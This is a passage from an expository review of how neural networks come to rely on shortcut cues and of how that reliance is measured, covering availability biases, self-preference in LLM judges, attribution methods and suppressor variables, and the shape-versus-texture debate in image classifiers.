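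They then turned the two cues into pictures of a circle and a square. The colour of the circle carried the proxy's value, the colour of the square carried the intended cue's value, and the size of each shape determined how available its cue was. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied too much on the circle when it was larger than the square and equally predictive. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, this bias persisted even if the circle's colour was less predictive. This may help explain why classifiers use the background of a photograph, which usually fills more of the picture than the object does.

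In photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, the researchers kept the bird's appearance 99% predictive and made the background increasingly predictive. ResNet-18 became much less accurate on images where the two conflicted, while the best classifier's accuracy hardly changed. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on the conflicting images. None of these changes affected how predictive the background was, which is good evidence that availability was responsible.

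### The kernel explanation

Hermann and colleagues explain the bias by treating a very wide network as a *kernel* method, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training examples. The similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel, depends on the network's design. They ask how slightly rescaling one cue would change the network's predictions. For a linear network, they prove that the predictions are equally sensitive to both cues, however much either is amplified. For a network of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the predictions are more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification and class mean.

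When two cues are equally predictive, the more amplified one always has the larger product. An 85% proxy overtakes a 90% intended cue once its amplification is about 1.23 times as large (1.28/1.04). The theory therefore agrees with the experiments that availability can outweigh predictivity. But it gives only the direction of the bias, not its size, and it covers only networks with one hidden layer. The proof also relies on approximations, including very small noise, so it doesn't fully support the paper's claim that shortcut bias is an inevitable consequence of nonlinear networks.

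In a follow-up, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found something similar in linear networks. They studied training data in which most examples of a class share the proxy and a few do not. They split a network's output into components called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that determines how fast the network learns it. The components that match the proxy have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them early, and they still have more influence when training ends.

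Suppose the examples form clusters whose centres lie at right angles to one another, each at a distance of 1 from zero. If a cluster holds a fraction $\pi$ of the data and $v$ is the average noise variance, the final weight on that cluster's direction has the size

$$|w| = \frac{\pi}{v + \pi}$$

When the noise variance is 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82, and one with 5% gets 0.33. When the variance is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.98. The data imbalance has a lasting effect only because examples within each cluster vary.

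The two papers use different standards, which explains the apparent conflict with the finding that linear networks are unbiased. The weights in the formula minimize a linear model's squared error on the training distribution, so they are not excessive compared with the best linear fit, but they make the model perform poorly when examples without the proxy become common. Lim and colleagues also consider a rival explanation, that networks rely on proxies because standard training pushes the classes as far apart as possible. This can't be the whole explanation, because they prove that the imbalance in a linear network's weights can persist under a heavy penalty on large outputs, which discourages such separation.

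The researchers also measured availability in photographs, by how closely a set of labels matches the main components of a network's kernel. In a ResNet-18 trained on birds and on celebrity faces, the proxy labels were more available than the true labels, though less predictive. That comparison is partly circular, because they chose the proxy labels by looking at the network's predictions. Their test with handwritten digits is more convincing. They put a small patch in the corner of most images of the digits 0 to 4, and its measured availability rose as they enlarged it from one pixel to a seven-by-seven square.

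### When every cue is equally good

A simpler way to reveal such preferences is to make every cue perfectly predictive. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues did this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) with a test called WCST-ML, named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to discover a rule for sorting cards and then switch to another.

In one version, the networks learned to sort simple figures into three classes. Colour, size, shape and orientation always varied together in training, so a network could use any of them and make no mistakes. The researchers then tested each network on every combination of the four cues and scored its answers against each cue. A network that used only colour would get 100% when scored by colour and 33% when scored by any other cue.

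All three types of network the researchers trained relied overwhelmingly on colour, with accuracy near 100% when scored by colour. The result varied little over ten random starting points. When they removed colour from the cues, the networks relied on size instead. In photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age were equally predictive, the networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. These three cues did not fully account for the networks' success on the faces, so the networks were probably also using an unlabelled cue.

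Comparing these networks with the best classifier would reveal no fault, because every choice of cue fits the training data perfectly. A test for invariance does distinguish them. If the designers intended the networks to use shape, a network that uses colour fails this test, however well it did in training.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preferences to simplicity. They looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue almost without error. It needed about 1,200 adjustable parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Many more parameter settings compute a simple rule than a complex one, so training is more likely to arrive at the simple rule. The researchers also shifted the parameters of trained networks at random and retrained them. As the shifts grew, networks that had used shape, size or orientation gradually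 switched to colour, while networks that had used colour kept using it after much larger shifts. The number of parameters needed is only a rough measure of simplicity and depends on the type of network, but the order of the cues closely matches ResNet's preferences.

### When people are the standard

Like Holt and Lotto's listeners, people who sort pictures do not weigh cues only by how well they predict the category. Malhotra and colleagues taught people and networks to sort artificial figures, made of coloured patches arranged in segments, into five categories. In the most informative experiments, the segments formed a shape that identified the category in 80% of the training figures, and the rest had no coherent shape. A second feature identified the category in every training figure. Depending on the experiment, this feature was the colour and position of one patch, the colour of one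 segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

Some test figures had the shape of one category and the second feature of another. Others had only one of the two features, which showed whether a person had learned a feature but preferred not to use it. Each experiment had 25 participants.

With the first three of these features, people relied on shape. When only the more predictive feature was available, their accuracy was 18% to 24%, compared with 20% for guessing. Someone who used shape perfectly and guessed on the shapeless figures would have been right 84% of the time in training, so ignoring the other feature reduced accuracy. The networks instead relied almost entirely on the more predictive feature. They did so even when the researchers first trained them on images designed to make them use shape, and even when the researchers then froze every layer except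 the last.

Whole-figure colour was the exception. When shape and colour were equally predictive, 12 of the 25 participants relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When shape was less predictive, only 7 of 25 new participants relied on it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people can respond to predictivity when the competing cue is easy to see and remember.

Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data drive learning in networks, while prior biases constrain people much more strongly. Their results don't fully establish the claim about networks. The networks already favoured the other features over shape when both were perfectly predictive. The experiments raised the relative predictivity of those favoured features but never made shape the more predictive, so they can't show whether the networks would give up a favoured feature for a better one. Hermann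 and colleagues found that their networks sometimes kept relying on a favoured feature even when another was more predictive.

By the statistical standard, an ideal learner would have learned both features, which neither the people nor the networks did, but only the people performed worse in training because of the feature they relied on. However, someone who wants a model to recognize objects as people do would consider the same networks badly biased.

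The weight people give a feature can also depend on whether they can learn to use it. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the figures no consistent shape, so nothing competed with the second feature. People reached 99% accuracy with whole-figure colour and 52% with patch size, but stayed at chance with the colour of one segment or the position of one patch. They failed to learn these local features even when told what to look for. The researchers suspect that such features overload working memory. If so, the low weight people give them isn't evidence that a model should ignore them.

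## Why can different measures disagree about the same model?

To compare a model with any of these standards, a researcher first has to measure its reliance, and measures can disagree even when the model is simple and its workings are fully known. Take a scorer that computes

$$\text{score} = q + 0.5\,p$$

where $q$ is a response's quality and $p$ is a proxy such as its length. Across responses, each follows a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. The cue weights are 1 and 0.5, but someone who can't see the formula has to infer them from the scores.

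### Four measurements of one scorer

The most direct method is to change one cue. If a researcher lengthens a response by one unit without changing its quality, the score rises by 0.5.

A researcher who can't edit the responses can regress the score on length alone, which gives a slope of 1.1. Of this, 0.5 comes from length itself and 0.6 from quality, because responses that are one unit longer are also 0.6 units better on average. Regressing the score on both length and quality recovers the true weights of 0.5 for length and 1 for quality, if the researcher has measured quality exactly.

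Another method removes the information in a cue by shuffling it across responses. To shuffle length, for example, we keep each response's quality but give it the length of another response chosen at random. The squared difference between two random draws from a standard bell curve averages 2. Quality has a weight of 1 in the score, so shuffling it produces an average squared change of 2. Length has a weight of 0.5, so shuffling it produces an average squared change of $0.5^2 \times 2$, or 0.5. By this measure, quality matters four times as much as length, although its weight is only twice as large, because the measure squares the changes.

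Finally, a researcher can test the scorer on responses where the two cues conflict. Suppose the scorer accepts a response if its score is above zero. A good but short response with $q = +1$ and $p = -1$ scores 0.5, so the scorer follows quality and accepts it. If $p$ is −3, the score is −0.5, so the scorer follows length and rejects it. A test containing only one of these kinds of response would show the scorer always following quality or always following length, depending on the kind chosen. The scorer follows quality in 68% of the conflicts that arise naturally among these responses, and in 75% of those on an evenly spaced square grid like the one Hermann and colleagues used.

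| Measurement | Question | Result for quality | Result for the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one cue by one unit | How far does the score move? | 1 | 0.5 |
| Regress the score on one cue alone | How much higher do responses with more of the cue score? | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Shuffle one cue | How much do scores change without its information? | 2 | 0.5 |
| Conflict, $q=+1$ and $p=-1$ | Which cue decides? | wins | loses |
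| Conflict, $q=+1$ and $p=-3$ | Which cue decides? | loses | wins |

Different measures can disagree about the same model and all be correct. Studies of image classifiers, for example, use both conflict tests and tests that remove a cue, and the two can give different results.

### Units and scales

The size of a weight depends on the units used. If one standard deviation of length is 200 words, a proxy weight of 0.5 per standard deviation is the same as 0.0025 per word, which looks negligible beside a weight of 1 on quality. Multiplying every score by ten would also multiply both weights by ten without changing any ranking.

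Shuffling results also depend on how much the test responses vary. If their lengths varied half as much, the mean squared change in score from shuffling length would fall from 0.5 to 0.125. Quality would then appear 16 times as important as length, even though the scorer had not changed.

Differences in scale also affect measurements of real judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight language models answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. The researchers used three measures of how much each judge favoured its own answers.

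| Judge | Rank of its own answer, compared with other judges' ranking of it | Score for its own answer, compared with other judges' scores (0–5 scale) | Share of competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 places better | 0.75 points lower | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 places better | 0.02 points higher | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 places better | 0.64 points higher | 30.2% |

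GPT-5.6 Terra is biased against itself when bias is measured by scores, but it has one of the strongest biases in its own favour when bias is measured by ranks. The two measures can disagree because a strict judge can give its own answer fewer points than other judges would and still rank it first. The win rate, like the slope of 1.1, mixes bias with quality. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer above the others, but the other judges also ranked it first overall. Qwen ranked its own answers slightly higher than the other judges did, but the answers were weak enough that they still ended up near the bottom.

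The researchers rely mainly on the rank comparison because it holds the answer fixed and doesn't depend on how generously a judge scores. The comparison probably overstates the bias slightly, because when a judge ranks its own answer higher, the other answers move down, which lowers the ranks used for comparison.

### Reliance measured by lost accuracy

Shuffling can also show how much a model's accuracy depends on a cue. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define *model reliance* as

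$$\text{MR} = \frac{\text{expected loss after shuffling the cue}}{\text{expected loss before shuffling}}$$

where the loss is a measure of prediction error, such as the squared difference between the score and the right answer. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. The measure can also be defined as a difference instead of a ratio.

This measure uses a loss, so its result depends on what counts as the right answer. If the right answer is true quality, the two-cue scorer's error on each response is $0.5p$, with a mean square of 0.25. Shuffling length replaces each error with another of the same typical size, so the loss stays at 0.25. The reliance on length is therefore 1.0, which means no reliance, even though length causes every error the scorer makes. The reliance on quality is 6.6.

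Now suppose the right answers are ratings from people who reward length as much as the scorer does, so that each rating is $q + 0.5p$ plus random noise with a variance of 0.5. Shuffling length then doubles the loss from 0.5 to 1.0, so the reliance on length is 2.0. Fisher and colleagues contrast their measure with one from Datta and colleagues, which is based on how much a model's predictions change, whether or not its accuracy falls. The shuffling results in the first table also measure changes in predictions, so they need no right answers.

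Ordinary shuffling can create unlikely combinations, such as a very long response of very low quality. Fisher and colleagues therefore also define a conditional version, which shuffles a cue only among cases that match on the others, though exact matches are hard to find when there are many cues. With the length-rewarding raters, shuffling length among responses of equal quality gives a reliance of 1.64 instead of 2.0. The conditional value is lower because quality already supplies some of the information in length.

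Researchers sometimes retrain the model without the cue instead, which shows how well the training procedure can do without it. In this example, the best scorer without length would raise its weight on quality from 1 to 1.3, and its loss would be 1.32 times as large. Fisher and colleagues point out that retraining compares two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the cue.

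### Equally accurate models

Fisher and colleagues also calculate a range they call *model class reliance*. They take every model of a given type whose loss is close to that of a reference model, and find the lowest and highest reliance on a cue among them.

With the length-rewarding raters, the linear scorers whose loss is within 10% of the lowest possible have a reliance on length between about 1.3 and 2.8. The least reliant scorer has weights of about 1.22 on quality and 0.23 on length, while the most reliant has weights of about 0.76 on both. An accuracy requirement that most developers would consider strict therefore allows length to have anywhere from about a fifth of the weight of quality to the same weight.

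The range can be useful when the model is secret. Fisher and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they built models that predicted the COMPAS score for violent reoffending from race, sex, age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony. Among the models that predicted the score nearly as well as their reference model, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on the other three factors ranged from 1.77 to 3.61.

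They conclude that race and sex are probably not the main influences on the COMPAS score. This assumes that at least one of their models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, whether COMPAS uses them directly or through proxies missing from the data. The data did include the number of prior offences, which they note can act as a proxy for race because arrest rates differ between groups. Race could therefore still influence the score through criminal records, even if the measured reliance on race is low.

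### Poorly measured quality

The regression on both cues recovered the scorer's true weights because it used the exact value of quality, $q$. In practice, researchers usually have only a rating of quality. Suppose the rating is $q$ plus an independent error with a variance of 1. Regressing the score on the rating and length gives a coefficient of about 0.87 for length and 0.39 for the rating. Length appears to have more than twice the weight of quality, although its true weight is half that of quality.

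The rating captures only part of the variation in quality. Length is correlated with quality, so its estimated weight includes some of the effect of quality that the rating misses. Even a scorer that ignored length would appear to give length a weight of 0.37 and quality a weight of 0.39.

Collecting more data does not remove this error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated a summer in which hot days increase both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced the correlation only to 0.33, while controlling for the actual temperature reduced it to −0.02. Across 10,000 simulations, controlling for the ratings left a statistically significant false association 92% of the time. Larger samples made false findings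 more likely because they made the same misattributed effect easier to detect.

The regression can also understate how much a scorer relies on length. If annotators reward length as much as the scorer does and make no random errors, their ratings match the scores exactly, and the regression gives length a weight of zero. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) describes a simulation in which adjusting scores for a surface artifact made them worse. With about 20% of the labels corrupted, the harm was still visible when the errors did not target the artifact, but the adjustment appeared to help when they did.

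Researchers who study preferences often can't tell in which direction a measure is wrong. In the original data for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers then had outputs regenerated with the lengths reversed, but could not rule out that this also changed their quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) adjusted ratings from a French site where users vote on chatbot responses. The models that used the most formatting fell the furthest, but it was impossible to tell from the votes whether the adjustment had removed a bias or a sign of real quality.

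Better controls can make an apparent bias disappear. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the model Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap between the scores it gave its own selections and the scores it gave others' selections. But nearly all the other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad, they found no significant preference among judges for their own selections. *Play Favorites* (2025) used human ratings to control for quality when estimating similar biases, but acknowledges that those ratings may not measure quality perfectly.

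The problem is worst when there is no measure of quality at all. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examine a common method that tries to estimate quality and bias together from a judge's choices between pairs of responses. The method models the log-odds that the judge prefers response $a$ to response $b$ as

$$(\theta_a - \theta_b) + c\,(x_a - x_b)$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown quality of each response, $x$ is a feature such as length and $c$ is the bias. Adding $\delta x$ to every quality and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged. In the two-cue example, a judge with a weight of 0.5 on length is indistinguishable from an unbiased judge of responses whose true quality is $q + 0.5p$.

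Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of comparisons by real judges. Every value of $c$ fitted equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. The method still produces an estimate because it assumes in advance that quality is unrelated to the feature. In their tests, the correction improved results only when the correlation between quality and the feature was below a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. Showing the judge terse and elaborate versions of the same content solves the problem, because the feature changes while quality stays the same. Methods that rewrite responses use the same principle.

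### Cues that cancel noise

A model can also rely on a cue that predicts nothing by itself. Such a cue is a *suppressor variable*, which is useful because it removes noise from another cue. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a blood test for diabetes in patients who ignored instructions not to eat breakfast. Their simplified formula for the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

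where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no connection with the disease.

The best model nevertheless uses breakfast to correct the reading. Its log-odds of diabetes rise by 0.4 for each unit of glucose and fall by 0.16 for each gram of carbohydrate. For a glucose reading of 129, it gives a 91% probability of diabetes if the patient ate 35 grams, but only 15% if the patient ate 60, because the larger breakfast explains more of the reading.

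Whether this model relies on breakfast depends on what the researcher changes. Adding 10 grams to the breakfast in the patient's record, without changing the glucose reading, lowers the log-odds by 1.6. If the patient eats 10 grams more, glucose also rises by 4 units, and the log-odds stay the same. Similarly, a language model that scores responses might use a confident tone to discount how knowledgeable a response sounds. Changing the model's internal measure of tone would then change the score, but rewriting the response in a different tone might not, because that would also change how knowledgeable it sounds.

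Suppressors can mislead people who use *attribution methods*, which divide credit for a prediction among the parts of the input. One popular method, the Shapley value, measures how much the prediction changes when a feature's value is revealed, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. In the diabetes example, large breakfasts get a negative Shapley value, which someone could misread as evidence that they protect against diabetes. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for a two-variable problem and showed that most of the attribution methods studied give credit to a suppressor. In simulations, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same for several methods, including shuffling.

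The credit correctly reflects that the model uses the suppressor, but it doesn't show that the suppressor predicts the label or that the model uses it as a shortcut. As *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out, a model may use an attribute only to remove its influence from other cues. Tanaka and colleagues call a feature spurious if it adds information about the target beyond the core features during training, but adds none once the model is in use. By that definition, breakfast is not spurious as long as it continues to affect glucose in the same way.

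Martin and Haufe propose a version of the Shapley value that uses knowledge of what causes what and gives breakfast no credit. It is therefore better suited to learning about diabetes than to finding out which inputs the model uses. Testing each cue alone would also give breakfast no credit, but Martin and Haufe warn that such tests can miss cues that matter only in combination. For example, if a label depends on whether two coin flips match, neither flip alone predicts it.

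Attribution methods may have a more basic problem with images. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. Some networks trained on images where a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful proxy. For others, the watermark appeared on half of each, which made it uninformative but a possible suppressor. The rest trained on images without watermarks.

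Accuracy tests showed the difference between the networks. Those trained with the informative watermark ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture 92% of the time on data similar to their training data, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Those trained with the uninformative watermark scored 89% on both tests.

Five attribution methods barely distinguished these two groups of networks. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in how much credit the methods gave that part of the picture, compared with 45% to 67% across all the networks for whether a watermark was visible in the test picture. Suppression can't explain this pattern, because the methods gave the watermark even more credit in networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues attribute the results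 mainly to the watermark's visual prominence. When they reversed the numerical coding of light and dark without changing the pictures themselves, two of the five methods consistently gave the marked area less credit than the same area without a watermark.

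## What do tests that set shape against texture show?

Researchers have used conflict tests and removal tests to find out whether image classifiers recognize objects by shape or by texture, and have reached opposite conclusions.

The best-known conflict test comes from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which analyse a picture by combining information from small neighbouring regions. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some evidence suggested that CNNs rely on texture, although many researchers believed that they combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. A CNN restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines, still had the right class among its first five guesses for 70% of ImageNet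 pictures.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first tested the networks on pictures with little or no texture, such as silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. Such pictures look very different from photographs, so unfamiliarity could also explain the failures. The researchers therefore made conflict images, which keep more of the statistics of natural pictures.

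The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. Animal textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur, while textures for manufactured objects often showed many similar objects side by side, such as bottles. All four networks in the study classified all of these pictures correctly. The researchers then used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

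Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers grouped the ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories. The score, usually called *shape bias*, ignores answers that match neither cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape choices}}{\text{shape choices} + \text{texture choices}}$$

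| | Shape choices | Texture choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The researchers also asked another ten people to ignore shape and choose the texture category. Even they showed a substantial preference for shape.

Changing the training pictures could change the networks' preference. When the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, texture no longer predicted the class, and a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, made simpler changes to the training pictures, such as blurring them, adding noise and distorting the colours, and produced networks that mostly chose shape. They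 also found that networks that mostly chose texture could still contain shape information, so a texture choice doesn't show that a network failed to detect the shape.

Conflict images are still in use. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used them and found that standard networks again favoured texture, but that training guided by language shifted them towards shape.

### Do the images favour texture?

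Style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, so a cat with elephant skin also has elephant skin as its background. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested how much this matters by keeping the same trained ResNet-50 and changing only the test images.

| Test images | Shape bias | Share of images classified by shape or texture |
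|---|---|---|
| Original conflict images | 21% | 66% |
| White background | 66% | 66% |
| White background, object at half size | 88% | 57% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89% | 43% |

Halving an object's width and height reduces its textured area to a quarter but its outline only to half, which may explain why the network relies more on shape when objects are smaller. The last two scores are less reliable than the second because they exclude many images that the network no longer recognized by either shape or texture.

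Geirhos and colleagues had also tried a white background, by cutting textures to the outline of an object. Their networks still preferred texture on these images, but less strongly. Wolff and Wolff found a preference for shape instead, and suggest the reason is that style transfer preserves contours inside the object, which a cut-out loses.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, adapted a test that psychologists use with children. The child sees an object with a made-up name and decides whether an object with the same shape or one with the same texture shares that name. To test a network, they compared its internal representations of the three pictures and counted the closer match as its choice. As they faded the background texture to white, every network chose shape more often. ResNet-50's share of shape choices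 rose from 2% to slightly above 50%.

Part of this preference for shape came from the test itself. Even an untrained ResNet-50 strongly favored shape, probably because the matching shapes occupied the same pixels. When the test used unfamiliar shapes at random positions, the untrained network chose shape at chance level. Several trained networks still chose shape more often than their untrained counterparts on this version, which is better evidence that they had learned to use shape.

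The human results may also be biased. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that people answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes of the objects. Someone who noticed both a cat's shape and an elephant's skin might choose the cat because its icon resembled the picture. Asking people to choose by texture would not remove this influence if they still answered with the same icons.

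People may also have been unable to identify many of the textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original conflict images. They correctly named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. In some images the texture hid the shape instead, as when elephant skin made a keyboard unrecognizable. Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged that many of their images were hard to recognize.

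### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognizes either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as if it identified the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A network's shape bias can therefore rise just because it gets worse at recognizing texture.

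The score also depends on which answers the researchers allow. If an image has the shape of a cat, a network's first choice might be rabbit and its second cat. If rabbit is not on the list of 16 categories, the network's answer becomes cat, and it gets credit for recognizing a shape that it would have called a rabbit. The CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested identified 20% of images by shape when limited to the 16 categories and 4% when allowed all the classes. For texture, the shares were 30% and 21%.

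Restricting the answers affects some networks more than others. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22% with the short list and just under 20% with the full one. A ResNet-50 with strong *adversarial training*, which uses pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes, had a shape bias of 74% with the short list and 90% with the full one.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which has 6,000 images in 20 categories. People recognize ten of the categories mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each image contains only one cue. To make the shape images, the researchers isolated the object, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. Another 66 people identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

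The new score uses the position of the correct answer in the network's full ranking of the classes. An image scores 1 if the correct answer comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. If the correct answers to three shape images come first, second and fourth, the shape sensitivity is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3$, or 0.58.

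| Network | Shape bias on conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

By these measures, the ordinary ResNet-50 recognizes shape and texture about equally well. Adversarial training seemed to make the network use shape much more when it was tested on the conflict images, but on REFINED-BIAS the network was worse at recognizing both cues. Eight versions of ResNet-50 trained on blended or partly masked pictures had a slightly lower shape bias than the ordinary network, but all eight were better at recognizing both cues.

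REFINED-BIAS avoids several faults of the conflict images, but it never makes the two cues compete, so it measures how well a network recognizes each cue rather than which one it would follow. The shape and texture images also show different objects, so equal sensitivity to shape and texture may reflect the choice of categories. When the researchers tried less distinctive categories, most of the expected differences between training methods were no longer statistically significant. They also validated the test partly by checking whether each training method had the effect they expected, which is weak evidence if the expectations were wrong.

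### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues took 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories and measured how much accuracy fell when they suppressed one cue. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each picture into a grid of nine squares and shuffled them. Shuffling 36 squares also broke up local shapes, such as the contours of parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

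Twenty people took part, and no one saw more than one version of the same picture. To avoid the problem with icons, they chose from a list of category names and could also answer "not clear". The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
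| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text, had the results closest to people's. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape.

The result did not depend on how correct answers were counted. In the main analysis, an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. When the network's highest-ranked category was taken as its answer instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy with local shape disrupted and 84% with texture reduced. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, disrupting local shape did more harm than reducing texture in 88% of the classes.

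The results differed for other kinds of images. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, perhaps because land types such as fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

### Dominance and dependence

These results don't necessarily contradict the conflict test. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, distinguish the cue that dominates when two cues disagree from the cue a model depends on to recognize ordinary images.

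A network can favor texture over shape without depending on texture. Suppose it gives a category 60 points for a matching texture and 40 for a matching shape. When the two cues conflict, it always chooses the category that matches the texture. But if 40 points are enough to recognize an object in an ordinary photograph, the network can lose either cue completely and still succeed.

Removal tests that compare two cues can also mislead when they damage one cue more than the other. Suppose texture contributes 60 points, shape contributes 40, and the network needs 65 to succeed. Destroying the shape leaves 60, so the network fails. Removing half the texture leaves $30 + 40 = 70$, so it succeeds. The network appears to depend only on shape, although removing all the texture would also make it fail.

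Burgert and colleagues' own checks suggest that shuffling removed more of the shape than filtering removed of the texture. With nearly the same filter settings as in the main experiment, about 52% of the texture remained, as measured by fine detail and local contrast. After they shuffled 36 squares, only about 18% of the shape remained, as measured by edges and gradients. But these percentages are not directly comparable. Jiang and colleagues show that moving a picture five pixels sideways greatly lowers the shape measures, although the object is just as recognizable.

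They propose comparing the two kinds of damage by how much harder the categories become to tell apart. They describe every picture with a fixed set of visual features that does not come from any of the networks being tested. Using the undamaged pictures, they find the combinations of features that best separate the 16 categories. Separability, $J$, is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and the damage is

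$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{damaged}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If damage reduces $J$ from 4 to 1, the SDI is 0.75.

The researchers blurred images to reduce texture and smoothly bent them to disrupt shape. At similar SDI, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. By this measure, the networks depended more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

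Matching the damage can't fully explain the reversal, because the researchers also replaced shuffling with bending. Even before any matching, with each method at one fixed setting, four of the five CNNs kept less accuracy after blurring than after bending. ResNet-50 kept 64% after blurring and 72% after bending. The SDI also depends on the chosen features, which may be more sensitive to one kind of damage than the other. The researchers fitted the SDI to the same 800 pictures they tested, using up to 512 dimensions, so some of the separation between the undamaged categories may be specific to that sample.

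### Side effects of removal

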